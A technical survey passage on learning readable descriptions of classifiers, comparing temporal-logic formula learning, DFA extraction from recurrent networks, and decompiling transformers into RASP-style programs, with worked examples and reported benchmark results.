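This is no easier to read than the regular expression inside it, but LDLf also has "and" and "not". A classifier that counts a's and b's separately can need an exponentially long regular expression, while in LDLf it is two short formulas joined by "and". Deciding whether any trace satisfies a formula has the same worst-case complexity in LDLf as in LTLf.

### Listing properties that every accepted trace has

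Shvo and colleagues propose extracting individual temporal properties from a DFA, as well as translating the whole DFA. By their definition, a DFA satisfies a formula if every trace it accepts does. Such a property is a necessary condition for acceptance, and can exist even when the DFA has no equivalent formula. For example, every trace that the even-a classifier accepts has either no a's or at least two, which LTLf can express. The trace a a a also meets this condition, but the classifier rejects it.

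One way to find such properties is to fill in a fixed set of templates with symbols and have software test each result against the DFA. Many templates come from Declare, a language for describing business processes by rules. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) sorts them into four groups: whether or how often something happens, choices between events, events that require other events, and events that exclude each other.

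The next table applies six templates to the running examples, with p and q standing for two different symbols.

| Template | Formula | Holds for a-then-b | Holds for even-a |
|---|---|---|---|
| eventually p | F p | never | never |
| no p at all | G ¬p | never | never |
| no q before p | (¬q U p) ∨ G ¬q | never | never |
| every p has a later q | G(p → F q) | p = a, q = b | never |
| every p has a later q before the next p | G(p → X(¬p U q)) | p = a, q = b | never |
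| every p has a q right after it | G(p → X q) | p = a, q = b | never |

For the a-then-b classifier, three of the 30 candidates hold. One of them, G(a → X b), describes the classifier exactly and implies the other two, so software that knows how the templates are related can report it alone. For the even-a classifier, none of the candidates holds, because each is false on at least one of the accepted traces *a a*, *b* and *c*. The templates may be unable to express a classifier's rule, so an empty list does not show that the classifier accepts everything.

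The number of candidates grows quickly with the alphabet. Crystal Island has 741 possible symbols, so a template with two symbols has 548,340 versions. Shvo and colleagues suggest choosing a smaller set of symbols that matter to the reader. Software can also read some rules directly from a model. An algorithm in *Bridging Imperative Process Models and Process Data Queries* (2025) collects the activities that can come directly after each activity in a process and generates the rule that one of them must come next. The same approach would show that only b can follow an a in the a-then-b classifier, but it would find nothing useful in the even-a classifier, where any symbol can follow any other.

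Some rules hold only because nothing triggers them. *Mining Constraints from Reference Process Models for Detecting Best-Practice Violations* (2024) notes that a trace with no p satisfies a rule such as "every p has a later q". If a classifier accepts no trace with a p, the rule holds for every possible q, and a description could list hundreds of such rules. Reporting once that p never occurs in accepted traces is more informative.

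Shvo and colleagues give two examples from trained classifiers. One, from Crystal Island, predicts whether a student's next goal is to talk to a character called Ford. Every trace it accepts satisfies

F(talk ford ∨ move sittingarea)

so the student must at some point talk to Ford or move to the sitting area. The formula alone does not reveal whether moving to the sitting area can be enough. But one of their generated explanations describes a rejected trace without *talk ford* that the classifier would have accepted if *move sittingarea* had followed. The classifier can therefore predict a conversation before it happens, as an early classifier should. Someone who knows the game can judge whether going to the sitting area is good evidence that a student is about to talk to Ford.

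The other classifier recognises a type of StarCraft player. Every trace it accepts contains *move produce* or *harvest produce*. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because Shvo and colleagues also show a rejected trace that begins with *move produce*. Starting with *harvest produce* is sufficient, since they report that the classifier accepts every such trace. A reader may well question a rule that determines the classification after one action. Necessary conditions alone would not have revealed this rule, so it is useful to search for both kinds. To find sufficient conditions, software can look for properties that every rejected trace has, since any trace without such a property must be accepted.

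### What the coffee classifier satisfies

Shvo and colleagues state that the coffee classifier has the property G F coffee, or "always eventually" coffee, but this is false on finite traces. The property requires every accepted trace to end in *coffee*, and the classifier accepts *coffee, H1*. The error is in both the 2020 preprint and the 2021 conference version, although the regular expression in the conference version correctly allows any symbols after *coffee*.

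The formula is also wrong over infinite traces, where it would require infinitely many visits to the coffee machine. An agent that gets coffee once and then stays in H1 forever keeps the classifier in its accepting state. The formula holds for the accepted traces in the training data because those paths end at the coffee machine. A reader who trusted the formula would wrongly conclude that the classifier accepts only traces that end there. Software could have caught the mistake by finding a two-symbol counterexample.

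The correct property is F coffee. Shvo and colleagues also mention "no restroom before coffee" as an example of a property to test, without stating whether it holds. It does not, because the classifier accepts *H2, restroom, H1, coffee*. A weaker version does hold, in which the agent visits no restroom before its first visit to H2, H3 or the coffee machine:

¬restroom U (H2 ∨ H3 ∨ coffee)

F coffee and this formula together still do not define the classifier, because the trace *H2, coffee* satisfies both but the classifier rejects it. Software can find such traces by converting the listed properties into a DFA and comparing it with the classifier, to show readers examples of what the list leaves out.

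## Learning a temporal formula from a model's answers

Software can learn a formula from a classifier's answers instead of translating an automaton. It collects traces, has the classifier label them, and searches for the smallest formula that is true on every accepted trace and false on every rejected one. This works on any classifier, including a DFA or a neural network, but the formula is certain to match the classifier only on the sampled traces.

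Some formula always fits the accepted and rejected traces, because it can list where each accepted trace differs from each rejected one. In their survey of these methods, *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) note that such a list overfits and misses the pattern. Looking for the smallest formula avoids this, but *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (2026) reports that finding it is NP-complete for almost all standard fragments of LTL.

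### Turning the search into a satisfiability problem

In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) use a SAT solver, a program that looks for true and false values that satisfy logical constraints. They define a formula's size as its number of distinct subformulas. For example, G(a → X b) has size 5, because it contains a, b, X b, a → X b and the whole formula.

For a given size n, the formula is a graph with nodes numbered 1 to n, one per subformula. Node n is the whole formula, and every node has a higher number than its operands. The solver chooses values for these variables:

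- x(i, λ) is true if node i has the label λ, which is a symbol or an operator;
- l(i, j) and r(i, j) are true if node j is the left or right operand of node i;
- y(i, t), with a separate copy for each trace, is true if the subformula at node i is true at position t.

One group of constraints ensures that the graph is a proper formula. Each node must have exactly one label, and node 1 must be a symbol. Another group defines the operators. If node i is a "not" with operand j, then y(i, t) is the opposite of y(j, t) at every position. If node i is a "next" with operand j, then y(i, t) equals y(j, t+1). Neider and Gavran wrote their constraints for infinite traces that end in a repeating part, and Ghosh and Neider adapted them to finite traces, where "next" must be false at the last position. The last constraint is that y(n, 0) must be true for every accepted trace and false for every rejected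 one.

The program starts with n = 1 and raises n until the constraints have a solution, so the first formula it finds is as small as possible.

Suppose the a-then-b classifier labels four traces, accepting *b* and *a b* and rejecting *a* and *b a*. At size 1, the candidates are a, b and c, and none fits. No formula of size 2 fits either, and the closest, F b, wrongly accepts *b a*. At size 3, the solver can choose b for node 1, F for node 2 and G for node 3, which gives G F b. The table shows the y variables for this solution, with one digit per position.

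| Node | Subformula | *b* (accepted) | *a b* (accepted) | *a* (rejected) | *b a* (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | 1 | 01 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | F b | 1 | 11 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | G F b | 1 | 11 | 0 | 00 |

The first digit of each entry in the bottom row matches the label, so the formula fits. But on finite traces G F b only means that the trace ends in b, which is not the classifier's rule. Adding two more traces rules this formula out, because the classifier accepts *c*, which does not end in b, and rejects *a c b*, which does. No formula of size 4 or less fits all six traces. At size 5, the solver could return either G(a → X b) or F a → X b, since both fit. The second formula means that if the trace contains an a anywhere, its second symbol is b.

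The trace *c a b* would distinguish the candidate formulas, because only G(a → X b) accepts it. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) automates the search for a trace that one candidate formula accepts and another rejects. Its software first tries a pool of at most 5,000 traces, then runs a wider search if none of them separates the candidates.

### How far the solver-based methods scale

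Neider and Gavran tested their first method on 192 samples generated from common LTL patterns. It often ran out of time when a sample's traces totaled more than about 2,000 symbols (for example, 200 traces of ten symbols each). Their second method finds small formulas that separate a few traces at a time, then combines them in a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests. With its best settings, it finished on all 192 samples, in 21 seconds on average. Its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the first method's, although about 70% were the smallest possible size.

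*Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019) presents a method designed for finite traces from the start. It searches for an alternating automaton, which can follow several branches at once and require all of them to succeed. Such an automaton needs only one state per subformula, so its structure gives the formula directly. In the active version, the learner proposes the smallest formula that fits in each equivalence query. Six simple formulas took 5 to 11 examples each, but learning became much slower above size 8.

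They also used formulas as classifiers. Simulated agents shipped five orders in one of four fixed sequences, and the method learned a formula to distinguish one sequence from the others. With a few examples of each sequence, the formulas were about as accurate as a deep network. Most had only size 3. One of these required order 5 to stay unshipped until a certain stacking space became available, which classified every trace correctly but did not describe the sequence in which the agent shipped its orders. The smallest formula that separates two sets of traces may rely on a side effect and can then fail on traces from another source.

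### Formulas that can count

LTLf cannot describe the even-a classifier, so none of these methods can learn it exactly. *Learning Interpretable Models in the Property Specification Language* (Roy, Fisman and Neider, 2020) extends the solver-based method to PSL, an industrial standard that adds regular expressions to LTL. PSL's "triggers" operator, written ρ ↦ φ, requires φ to be true at the end of every prefix that matches the regular expression ρ. For example, (true;true)\* ↦ p means that p is true at every second position.

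On finite traces, the even-a classifier becomes

(b|c)\*a(b|c|a(b|c)\*a)\* ↦ X true

The expression on the left matches prefixes with an odd number of a's, and the right side requires another symbol after each such prefix, so the full trace cannot have an odd number of a's. As with LDLf, most of the formula is a regular expression, so it is no easier to read than the expression alone.

The extra expressive power makes learning somewhat slower. With a limit of 30 minutes per sample, the PSL learner timed out on 38% of 1,217 samples generated from LTL formulas, compared with 25% for the LTL learner. On 390 samples generated from PSL formulas, both learners timed out on more than half. The PSL learner used the new operators on 68 of these samples and recovered the original formula on 40.

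### Faster search

Newer programs enumerate formulas instead of using a solver. They start with the symbols and build larger formulas from smaller ones, storing each formula's truth values as a row of bits. On the trace *a b b*, b has the row 011. Shifting it left gives 110, the row for X b. Operations like this shift let a computer evaluate many formulas very quickly. G b has the same row as b on this trace. If two formulas have the same rows on every trace in the sample, the programs keep only one. Valizadeh, Fijalkow and Berger published a version for graphics processors (GPUs) in 2024.

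The number of formulas still grows exponentially with size, so *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) stops the full enumeration at around size 8. Its program, Bolt, then uses only "and" and "or" to combine the formulas it has found. This stage needs only the first bit of each row, which shows whether the whole trace satisfies the formula.

With a limit of 60 seconds per task, Bolt solved 14,374 of 15,595 tasks, while Scarlet, the best earlier program for ordinary processors, solved 11,468. Bolt was over 100 times faster than Scarlet on more than 70% of the tasks, and its formulas were at least as small in 98% of cases. The GPU program can only handle shorter traces, but it solved 10,948 of the 11,038 tasks within its limits, while Bolt solved 10,259 of them.

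These programs have made the search practical for many samples that the early methods could not solve, but they were tested on artificial tasks with no wrong labels. The traces had at most 64 symbols, while the logs in the BootCompleted malware dataset average 206. Bolt also does not guarantee finding the smallest formula. If its search fails, it splits the sample, solves the parts separately and joins the results, which can produce a formula closer to a list of cases than a rule.

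### Learning from accepted traces only

Without rejected traces, the smallest formula that fits is "true". In their 2022 work on positive examples, Roy and colleagues handle this by setting a maximum size and searching for an LTLf formula that allows as little as possible beyond the given traces. They use the same approach for DFAs.

The faster method starts with "true" as its current formula φ. It then uses the solver to find another formula φ′ that fits the traces and excludes at least one trace that φ allows. If φ′ allows only traces that φ also allows, it replaces φ. Otherwise, the software generates a trace that satisfies φ′ but not φ and treats it as a rejected trace from then on, which rules out φ′. The search ends when the solver finds no further candidate.

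The search can end at any of several formulas, and the one it returns may still allow traces that the true rule excludes. In a test on 12 common patterns, with 10,000 accepted traces for each, only five of the learned formulas excluded everything the true rule excludes. The software also compared formulas only on traces of up to eight symbols, because a full guarantee would require astronomically long traces, so it may have missed tighter formulas.

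On data from a simulated drone, the method found that the drone either always glided or never did, and that every change of yaw came with a change of roll. An engineer can easily judge whether such rules make sense. But the rules may reflect which flights the simulation happened to include, and without rejected traces, an engineer cannot tell from the data whether the drone could fly any other way.

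### Formulas for measured signals

Learning an STL formula also requires choosing numbers. Bathie and colleagues divide the methods into those that fit the numbers in a fixed template and those that search for the formula and its numbers together. Applications include monitoring assisted ventilation in intensive care, using electrocardiograms to distinguish heart conditions, and detecting when pilots lose attention.

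The template G[0,10](speed < k) has one unknown number, k. Suppose the accepted traces reach top speeds of 22 and 27 in the interval, and the rejected ones reach 34 and 41. Any k above 27 and up to 34 separates them, so a reader who sees "speed < 30" could wrongly take 30 for a limit that the classifier has learned. Software should therefore report the whole range or test the classifier on traces with top speeds within it. With accepted traces only, a natural choice is the tightest threshold that fits, here just above 27. TeLEx, a method that Roy and colleagues cite, uses a measure of tightness to choose the threshold.

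Neider and Gavran note that the early STL learners relied on templates from the user or allowed only very restricted formulas. One of them, by Bombara and colleagues, built decision trees from STL conditions that the user had to supply. A template makes the search easier and the result more predictable, but the learner cannot find patterns the template does not allow.

### Explaining a network one region at a time

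Ghosh and Neider's program, LEXR, applies formula learning to recurrent networks. It takes a network and a *query*, an LTLf formula that selects the traces the user wants to understand. It then searches for a formula that is true on exactly the traces that satisfy the query and that the network accepts. For example, if a network accepts only traces that are all a's or all b's, and the query is F a, the correct formula is G a.

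LEXR alternates between two components:

1. The learner uses the solver-based method to find the smallest formula that fits all the counterexamples so far.
2. The verifier draws random traces and checks on each one whether the formula is true exactly when the network accepts the trace and the query holds.
3. If the verifier finds a disagreement, it passes the trace and its correct label to the learner, and the loop repeats.
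4. If it finds none, LEXR stops and returns the formula.

The verifier draws as many traces as Mayr and Yovine's test for DFAs, so a formula that passes has the same PAC guarantee. The loop may never end, because LTLf may be unable to describe the network's behaviour. In that case, LEXR stops at a time limit and returns its latest formula without the guarantee.

Ghosh and Neider modified Mayr and Yovine's method to accept queries and compared LEXR with it. They set ε = δ = 0.05 and a time limit of 400 seconds, and repeated each experiment 250 times. The networks were small LSTMs. The table gives averages for two of them, trained on the languages F a and F(a ∧ X b). Accuracy is the share of separate test traces on which the description gives the right answer for the query.

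| Network | Query | Formula size | Formula accuracy | Formula time | DFA states | DFA accuracy | DFA time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F a | true | 2.0 | 100% | 3.1 s | 2.0 | 100% | 0.3 s |
| F a | false | 1.0 | 100% | 0.9 s | 80.9 | 44.7% | timeout |
| F a | F b | 5.0 | 100% | 13.5 s | 27.3 | 98.5% | 218 s |
| F a | F ¬b | 2.0 | 100% | 3.1 s | 2.0 | 100% | 0.3 s |
| F(a ∧ X b) | true | 5.0 | 100% | 16.0 s | 3.0 | 100% | 0.4 s |
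| F(a ∧ X b) | false | 1.0 | 100% | 0.9 s | 1.0 | 100% | 0.3 s |
| F(a ∧ X b) | F c | 6.9 | 56.9% | timeout | 43.7 | 99.0% | 382 s |
| F(a ∧ X b) | G a | 1.0 | 100% | 0.8 s | 1.0 | 100% | 0.3 s |

LEXR fails here only on the query F c. The expected answer, F c ∧ F(a ∧ X b), has size 8, but the learner ran out of time at size 7, with formulas such as (F X b) ∧ (a U ¬X b). This formula does not mention c, so it cannot test whether a trace satisfies the query. It accepts *a a b*, which has no c, and rejects *a b b c*, which has both a c and an a followed by b. A formula just one size smaller than the expected answer was thus little more accurate than random guessing, while the DFAs were almost always right.

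For a network trained on balanced parentheses, LEXR's formulas were 100% accurate on nine of twelve queries, but none of those nine involves matching one parenthesis with another. For six of them, the answer is that the network accepts nothing, and for the other three, that it accepts traces without parentheses. The remaining three queries do involve matching, and they include the one about the network's whole behaviour. LEXR timed out on all three, with an average accuracy of 54%.

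For two of these three queries, LEXR returned the same complicated formula. It requires that a trace does not start with a closing parenthesis, does not end with an opening one, and contains an opening one if it contains a closing one. All balanced traces meet these conditions, but so does the unbalanced trace ((). A formula like this is useful as a list of necessary conditions, but not as a description of the network.

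### The network that broke the a-then-b rule

Ghosh and Neider also trained a network on the a-then-b language. It made no mistakes on its test set, which held about 1,200 random traces. With the query "true", the expected answer was G(a → X b), but LEXR returned

G((X(c U b)) U (b ∨ c))

The learned formula is equivalent to G(a → X(c U b)), which allows any number of c's between an a and its b. The learner moved away from the expected rule because the verifier found a 34-symbol trace that breaks the rule but that the network accepts. The violation is at the sixth symbol, an a followed by c and then b. In the example of connections and certificate checks, the network accepted a log with a late check.

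Ordinary testing can easily miss this. Only about one in 1,900 uniformly random traces of 34 symbols satisfies the a-then-b rule, so a classifier that rejected every trace would be over 99.9% accurate on them.

The accepted trace proves that the network breaks the rule, but it does not prove that the new formula is right. With the query F a, LEXR returned a formula based on G(a → (a U b)), which lets several a's share one b but allows no c between an a and the next b. The two formulas classify *a c b* and *a a b* differently. Both traces contain an a, so they fall within both queries, and at least one formula must be wrong about each. Someone checking the network should run it on short traces like these.

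The guarantee allows such contradictions because it measures errors as a share of all random traces, not just those that satisfy the query. If only 1% of random traces satisfy a query, the formula "false" is wrong on at most 1% of traces, even if the network accepts every trace that satisfies the query. That is well within ε = 0.05, and "false" would pass a first test of 74 traces at least 48% of the time. Drawing test traces only from those that satisfy the query would fix this.

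LEXR also found faults in a network for email addresses that was 99.97% accurate in testing. Valid addresses cannot start with a digit, but the verifier found several traces that do and that the network accepts. The correct formula for traces starting with a digit was "false", which accepts nothing. LEXR returned a formula with five nested "next" operators, which requires the sixth symbol to be a full stop. This formula summarises the accepted traces poorly, since it does not even require the first symbol to be a digit. On queries where the network behaved incorrectly, the extracted DFAs were more accurate but averaged over 100 states. The counterexamples may be more useful to a reader than the formula or the DFAs.

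### Is a smaller formula easier to read than a DFA?

Ghosh and Neider conclude that LEXR's explanations are easier to interpret because they are smaller. They compare the number of subformulas with the number of states, but these are different units. For the language F(a ∧ X b), the DFA has three states and the formula has size 5, but this doesn't show that the DFA is easier to read. As with DISC's DFAs, counting states also ignores the transitions. Camacho and McIlraith point out that the DFA for p U q has three states but 24 transitions when each of three propositions can be true or false at every step. A diagram could replace most of these with a few arrows labelled by conditions, so the number of transitions depends on how someone draws the DFA.

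Formula size is an imperfect measure of readability. It counts a repeated subformula once, although a reader has to read every occurrence. LEXR's answer to the query F a has size 7 but contains 15 symbols and operators when written out in full. Equivalent formulas of the same size can also differ in clarity. G((X(c U b)) U (b ∨ c)) and G(a → X(c U b)) both have size 7, but only the second shows directly what must follow an a.

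Some of the DFAs in the comparison were also far larger than necessary. An exact DFA for the intended language needs six states for the query F c, but the extracted DFAs averaged 43.7. For F b on the first network, it needs four, but the average was 27.3. The clearest case is the query "false", for which the correct DFA rejects everything and has one state, whatever the network does. The DFAs extracted from one network for this query averaged 80.9 states. L\* never builds more states than the smallest correct DFA if the answers it receives are consistent, so this average points to a fault in the extraction. One possible cause is that the membership queries went to the network without the user's query, while the equivalence test included it. This would also explain why the same query gave one state for the other network. That network rejects every one-symbol trace, so the first DFA already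 rejected everything.

The results therefore show that LEXR's formulas were smaller than the DFAs from this particular extraction, not that formulas are generally smaller than DFAs. Testing whether people read shorter formulas more accurately would require experiments with readers.

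## Extracting readable programs from transformers

Transformers have no single running state, so a method can't group state vectors into the states of a DFA, as it can with a recurrent network. A transformer instead keeps a vector for every position in the trace, and each position can use information from all the earlier ones. Methods that use only the network's outputs, such as L\* with random tests, still work, but a method that uses the network's weights needs a notation that fits how a transformer computes.

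Each layer of a transformer has two parts. In the first, several attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head scores that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values at those positions. In the second part, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately. Both parts add their results to the position's vector.

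### Grouping a transformer's vectors anyway

Researchers can still group the vectors at one layer and count how often one group follows another. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) tested whether the resulting automata describe anything a transformer has learned. He trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, each of which tends to produce certain visible symbols. He knew the true transition probabilities, so he could measure the error in the extracted ones. In the table, 0 would be a perfect match.

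| How clearly the symbols reveal the state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Shuffled states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

When the symbols clearly revealed the state, an untrained transformer with random weights gave almost as good an automaton as a trained one, so the automaton's accuracy was no evidence of what the transformer had learned. Training clearly helped only when the symbols moderately revealed the state. When they barely revealed it, the method did no better than chance.

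X also gave the method information that would be missing in practice, namely the correct number of states and the true states, which it used to name the groups. Anyone who extracts an automaton by grouping vectors should run the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network.

### A programming language that mirrors attention

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, who developed the refinement method for recurrent networks, introduced RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) in 2021. This small programming language has operations that correspond to the parts of a transformer:

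- *select* chooses which positions each position looks at;
- *aggregate* averages a value over the selected positions;
- elementwise operations calculate a new value at each position from the values already there.

The first two together act like an attention head, and the third acts like an MLP. A program in this style for the a-then-b classifier needs four lines:

```
previous = aggregate(select the position just before, symbol)
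broken   = 1 if previous is a and symbol is not b, otherwise 0
share    = aggregate(select all positions so far, broken)
accept   = share is 0 and symbol is not a
```

The value of *accept* at the last position is the classifier's answer. On the trace a c b, the program calculates these values:

| | a | c | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| previous | none | a | c |
| broken | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| share | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
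| accept | no | no | no |

The DFA records a violation by staying in the trap state q2. The program has no such state, so it detects the violation again at every later position by averaging over all positions so far.

The even-a classifier is harder to write this way. An average gives the share of a's in the trace, but the answer depends on whether their number is even. In a trace of n symbols, changing one symbol to an a raises the share by only 1/n, so the difference in share between an odd and an even number of a's shrinks as traces get longer.

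### Transformers and star-free languages

Yang, Chiang and Angluin proved in 2024 that masked hard-attention transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages when they receive no information about position numbers. With hard attention, each head puts all its weight on a single position, and masking restricts it to positions on one side, such as earlier ones. LTLf describes the same languages, so every such transformer has an equivalent formula, and vice versa. A transformer of this kind can implement the a-then-b classifier, but none can implement the even-a classifier.

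We can learn little about a particular trained model from this theorem. Most transformers spread their attention over many positions and do receive position numbers, so they can also recognise languages that are not star-free. The theorem covers what some choice of weights could compute, not what training finds, and the equivalent formula may be far too long to read. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, point out that such theoretical results give no way to extract the rules a given model has learned.

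### Decompiling a trained transformer

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that extracts readable programs from transformers, at least small ones. The method translates an ordinary trained transformer into a dialect of RASP called D-RASP in four steps.

**Rewriting the model.** The vector at each position is a sum of contributions from different paths through the network. D-RASP gives each path its own variable. One variable might hold the symbol at this position, and another the average of the symbols that a certain head attended to. The method then multiplies the trained matrices along each path. For a head that compares symbols with symbols, this produces a table with one row and one column per symbol, showing how strongly each symbol attracts attention from each other symbol. A reader can interpret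 this table, but not the original matrices.

The translation assumes that a transformer's layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by the spread of its own values, can be replaced with a fixed scaling. If this replacement changes nothing, the program gives exactly the same outputs as the transformer. However, the program can be very long. For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, a transformer with one layer and four heads became a program of 56 lines, while one with four layers of four heads became a program of 16,201,616 lines.

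**Pruning.** The method gives each connection in the network a gate, then trains the gates to keep the outputs close to the original while closing as many gates as possible. A constant replaces whatever a closed gate blocks. To avoid writing out millions of lines, the method first removes whole connections between heads and layers, then separates the remaining ones into paths. Both programs for finding the most frequent symbol shrank to the same three lines. These average the symbols seen so far to get each symbol's share, use the shares as scores, and predict the symbol with the highest score.

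The method tries to replace each remaining table or function with one from a library, such as "look at the position just before" or "keep only the largest value". This worked for 34% of the select operations, 30% of the tables that produce the output scores and 19% of the MLP operations. Readers have to interpret the rest from plots.

**Testing the program.** Huang and colleagues run the program and the transformer on random inputs of up to 150 symbols. The two match on an input only if they agree at every position that counted in training. The researchers accept the shortest program that matches on at least 90% of inputs, so an accepted program may disagree with the model on up to one input in ten. Like the random tests for extracted DFAs, this test can miss rare faults.

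### Which transformers have a short program

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 symbols and also tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task they kept the model that was most accurate on the longer inputs. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, including sorting numbers and copying a string without repeated symbols, the best model stayed at least 90% accurate on the longest inputs, and decompilation succeeded. On the other three (parity, binary addition and copying a string with repeats), no model reached that accuracy, and decompilation failed. The parity task is the even-a classifier with 1s instead of a's. Its best model was 94% accurate on short inputs but 63% accurate on the longest, where guessing would give about 50%.

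They also trained models on 17 regular languages. Each model read valid traces and predicted which symbols could come next. Sorting their results by type of language shows how they relate to the theorem:

| Type of language | Languages | Model still accurate on the longest traces | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Not star-free, but the position alone gives the answer | 3 | 3 | 1 |
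| Not star-free, and the answer depends on counting certain symbols | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The second row includes the language of even-length traces of a's. A transformer that receives position numbers can recognise this language, although the transformers in the theorem cannot. The first row shows that a star-free language does not guarantee a readable program. One of the three failures was on the rule "no three 0s in a row", which is about as simple as the a-then-b rule. In all five cases where an accurate model could not be decompiled, the fixed scaling changed the model's answers too much.

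One of these five models had to check that the latest symbol other than 2 was a 0. It was 100% accurate, but Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because they did not design a test set with especially hard traces. So failure to decompile may sometimes point to a weakness that random testing missed.

Whether a model can be decompiled is strongly but not perfectly linked to its accuracy on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues trained ten copies of each of several models from different random starting points. For one task, two of the ten copies could be decompiled although none was accurate on the longest inputs. For another, all ten were accurate but only seven could be decompiled. The starting point can also change the decompiled program. All ten copies trained to find the most frequent symbol gave the same program, while nine decompiled copies of a model that reverses strings gave four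 different ones.

This pattern seriously limits the method's use for checking classifiers. A readable description is most valuable when a model has learned a shortcut that works only on familiar inputs, and the method usually fails to describe such models. Restricting the comparison to short inputs does not reliably help. Of the six models that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 symbols but failed on longer ones, the method could decompile only three, even for the short inputs.

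### Training a transformer to be readable

*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes the Discrete Transformer, which avoids the problem of tangled vectors by changing the network before training. Each position holds a list of separate numbers. An attention head can copy only one number from one position, and each MLP is split into small units that usually take two numbers and return one. The network appends every result to the list, so nothing overwrites an earlier value. As in DeepDFA, training gradually lowers a temperature until each choice of input is definite.

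The software then works out what each part does. It checks whether an attention head always attends a fixed number of positions back, or always selects the largest or smallest value among the last few positions. For each MLP unit, it records inputs and outputs and searches for a formula that fits them. Finally, it works backwards from the output, replacing each number with its formula, and writes the result as Python code.

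One of the tasks is to decide whether exactly one of the last two binary digits is 1. With V0 as the current digit and V1 and V2 both holding the previous one, the central lines of the extracted program are

```
V3 = ((V1 - 0.41) * ((V0 - 0.41) * 3.57)) - 0.61
output = -0.56 * V3 + 0.17 * V0 + 0.10 * V2 + 0.07 * V1
```

Few readers would recognise the rule in this form. After rounding, algebra software simplifies it to x + y − 2xy, where x and y are the two digits. This is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same.

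The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers. On the other four, they reached 99% on binary addition, 98% on balanced parentheses, 67% on dividing a binary number by three and 2% on simulating motion in a magnetic field. They also closely matched five tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average. But Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, so the results do not show how often the method would work on an arbitrary task.

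The perfect score on parity needs careful interpretation because Huang and colleagues' transformers failed on a task with the same name. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the model must give the parity after every digit and can see the earlier answers. It only has to combine the previous answer with the next digit, so the earlier answers serve as the running state a transformer otherwise lacks.

The inputs also always have ten numbers, and this length can end up in the code. The program for a running total adds the current value to the one nine positions back. This works because the answers follow the ten inputs in one sequence, which puts the next input nine positions before the latest answer. With 20 inputs, the distance would be 19 and the program would be wrong. Testing only inputs of length ten could not reveal this error, but a person who knows the layout can find it by reading the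 code.

Different settings can produce different programs for the same task. When Zhang and colleagues removed all the MLP units, the model used a head that picks the largest value, rather than arithmetic, to find the larger of two numbers. An oversized model for simulating a spring gave 96 lines of code, but only 34 when training penalised unnecessary outputs. Both changes must be made before or during training, so the method is an alternative to an ordinary transformer and cannot be used to check an existing one.

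### Describing parts of a language model

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to have a simple RASP program, because its training data is so varied. Researchers have therefore looked for readable descriptions of individual parts of models.

Friedman and colleagues describe what activates features in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. A feature is a direction in the model's vectors that ideally stands for one property of the text, and a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, finds these directions. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Friedman and colleagues instead derive three types of rule from the weights:

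- A skip-gram rule activates a feature when one word follows another at any distance, such as "then" after "If".
- An absence rule suppresses a feature when a certain word is present. One feature responds to the ends of web addresses, but much less if "twitter" appears earlier.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs, such as a feature that responds more strongly when "games" is repeated.

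Example texts are not enough to identify a feature's absence rules. The texts that activate the web address feature most strongly would all contain web addresses and would not reveal the exception for "twitter". Friedman and colleagues confirmed the suppression by adding such words to the start of texts, which weakened the features. It is unclear how common these rules are, because the paper's estimates range from over a quarter of features to a majority.

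For most features, about 100 skip-gram rules were enough to predict well whether the feature was active, although the rules worked less well in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it compared the texts that activated a feature most strongly with texts that did not activate it at all. One hundred rules are also a lot to read for one feature, and GPT-2 small has thousands of features.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had a language model write Python programs that predict how attention heads distribute their weight across words. They produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150. A program's score is the overlap between its weights and the head's, divided by the total that either covers. If a head puts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two words and the program puts all its weight on the first, the score is 0.8/1.2,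 or 67%. The average for GPT-2 was 69% in the main results and 61% in an appendix, using the best program for each head. For 96% of the heads, the best program was written for a different head.

Hayes and colleagues also replaced heads in the models with the programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held up until they had replaced 30–40% of the heads. But many of the replaced heads attend mostly to the first word, and may do little. In TinyLlama, one of the models, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs. A successful replacement therefore shows that a program is good enough to replace the head, but not that the head did anything important. The programs also predict only which words a head attends to, not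 what the model does with the information.

Language models can describe a small network directly from its weights. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 examined three small language models trained on Python code, Japanese in Latin letters and English. It found the attention head that copies earlier text in all 15 attempts, but it answered "English" every time it was asked about the training language. Its description mixed what it found in the weights with what it expected. A program is easier to check than such a description because software can run it and compare its outputs with the network's.

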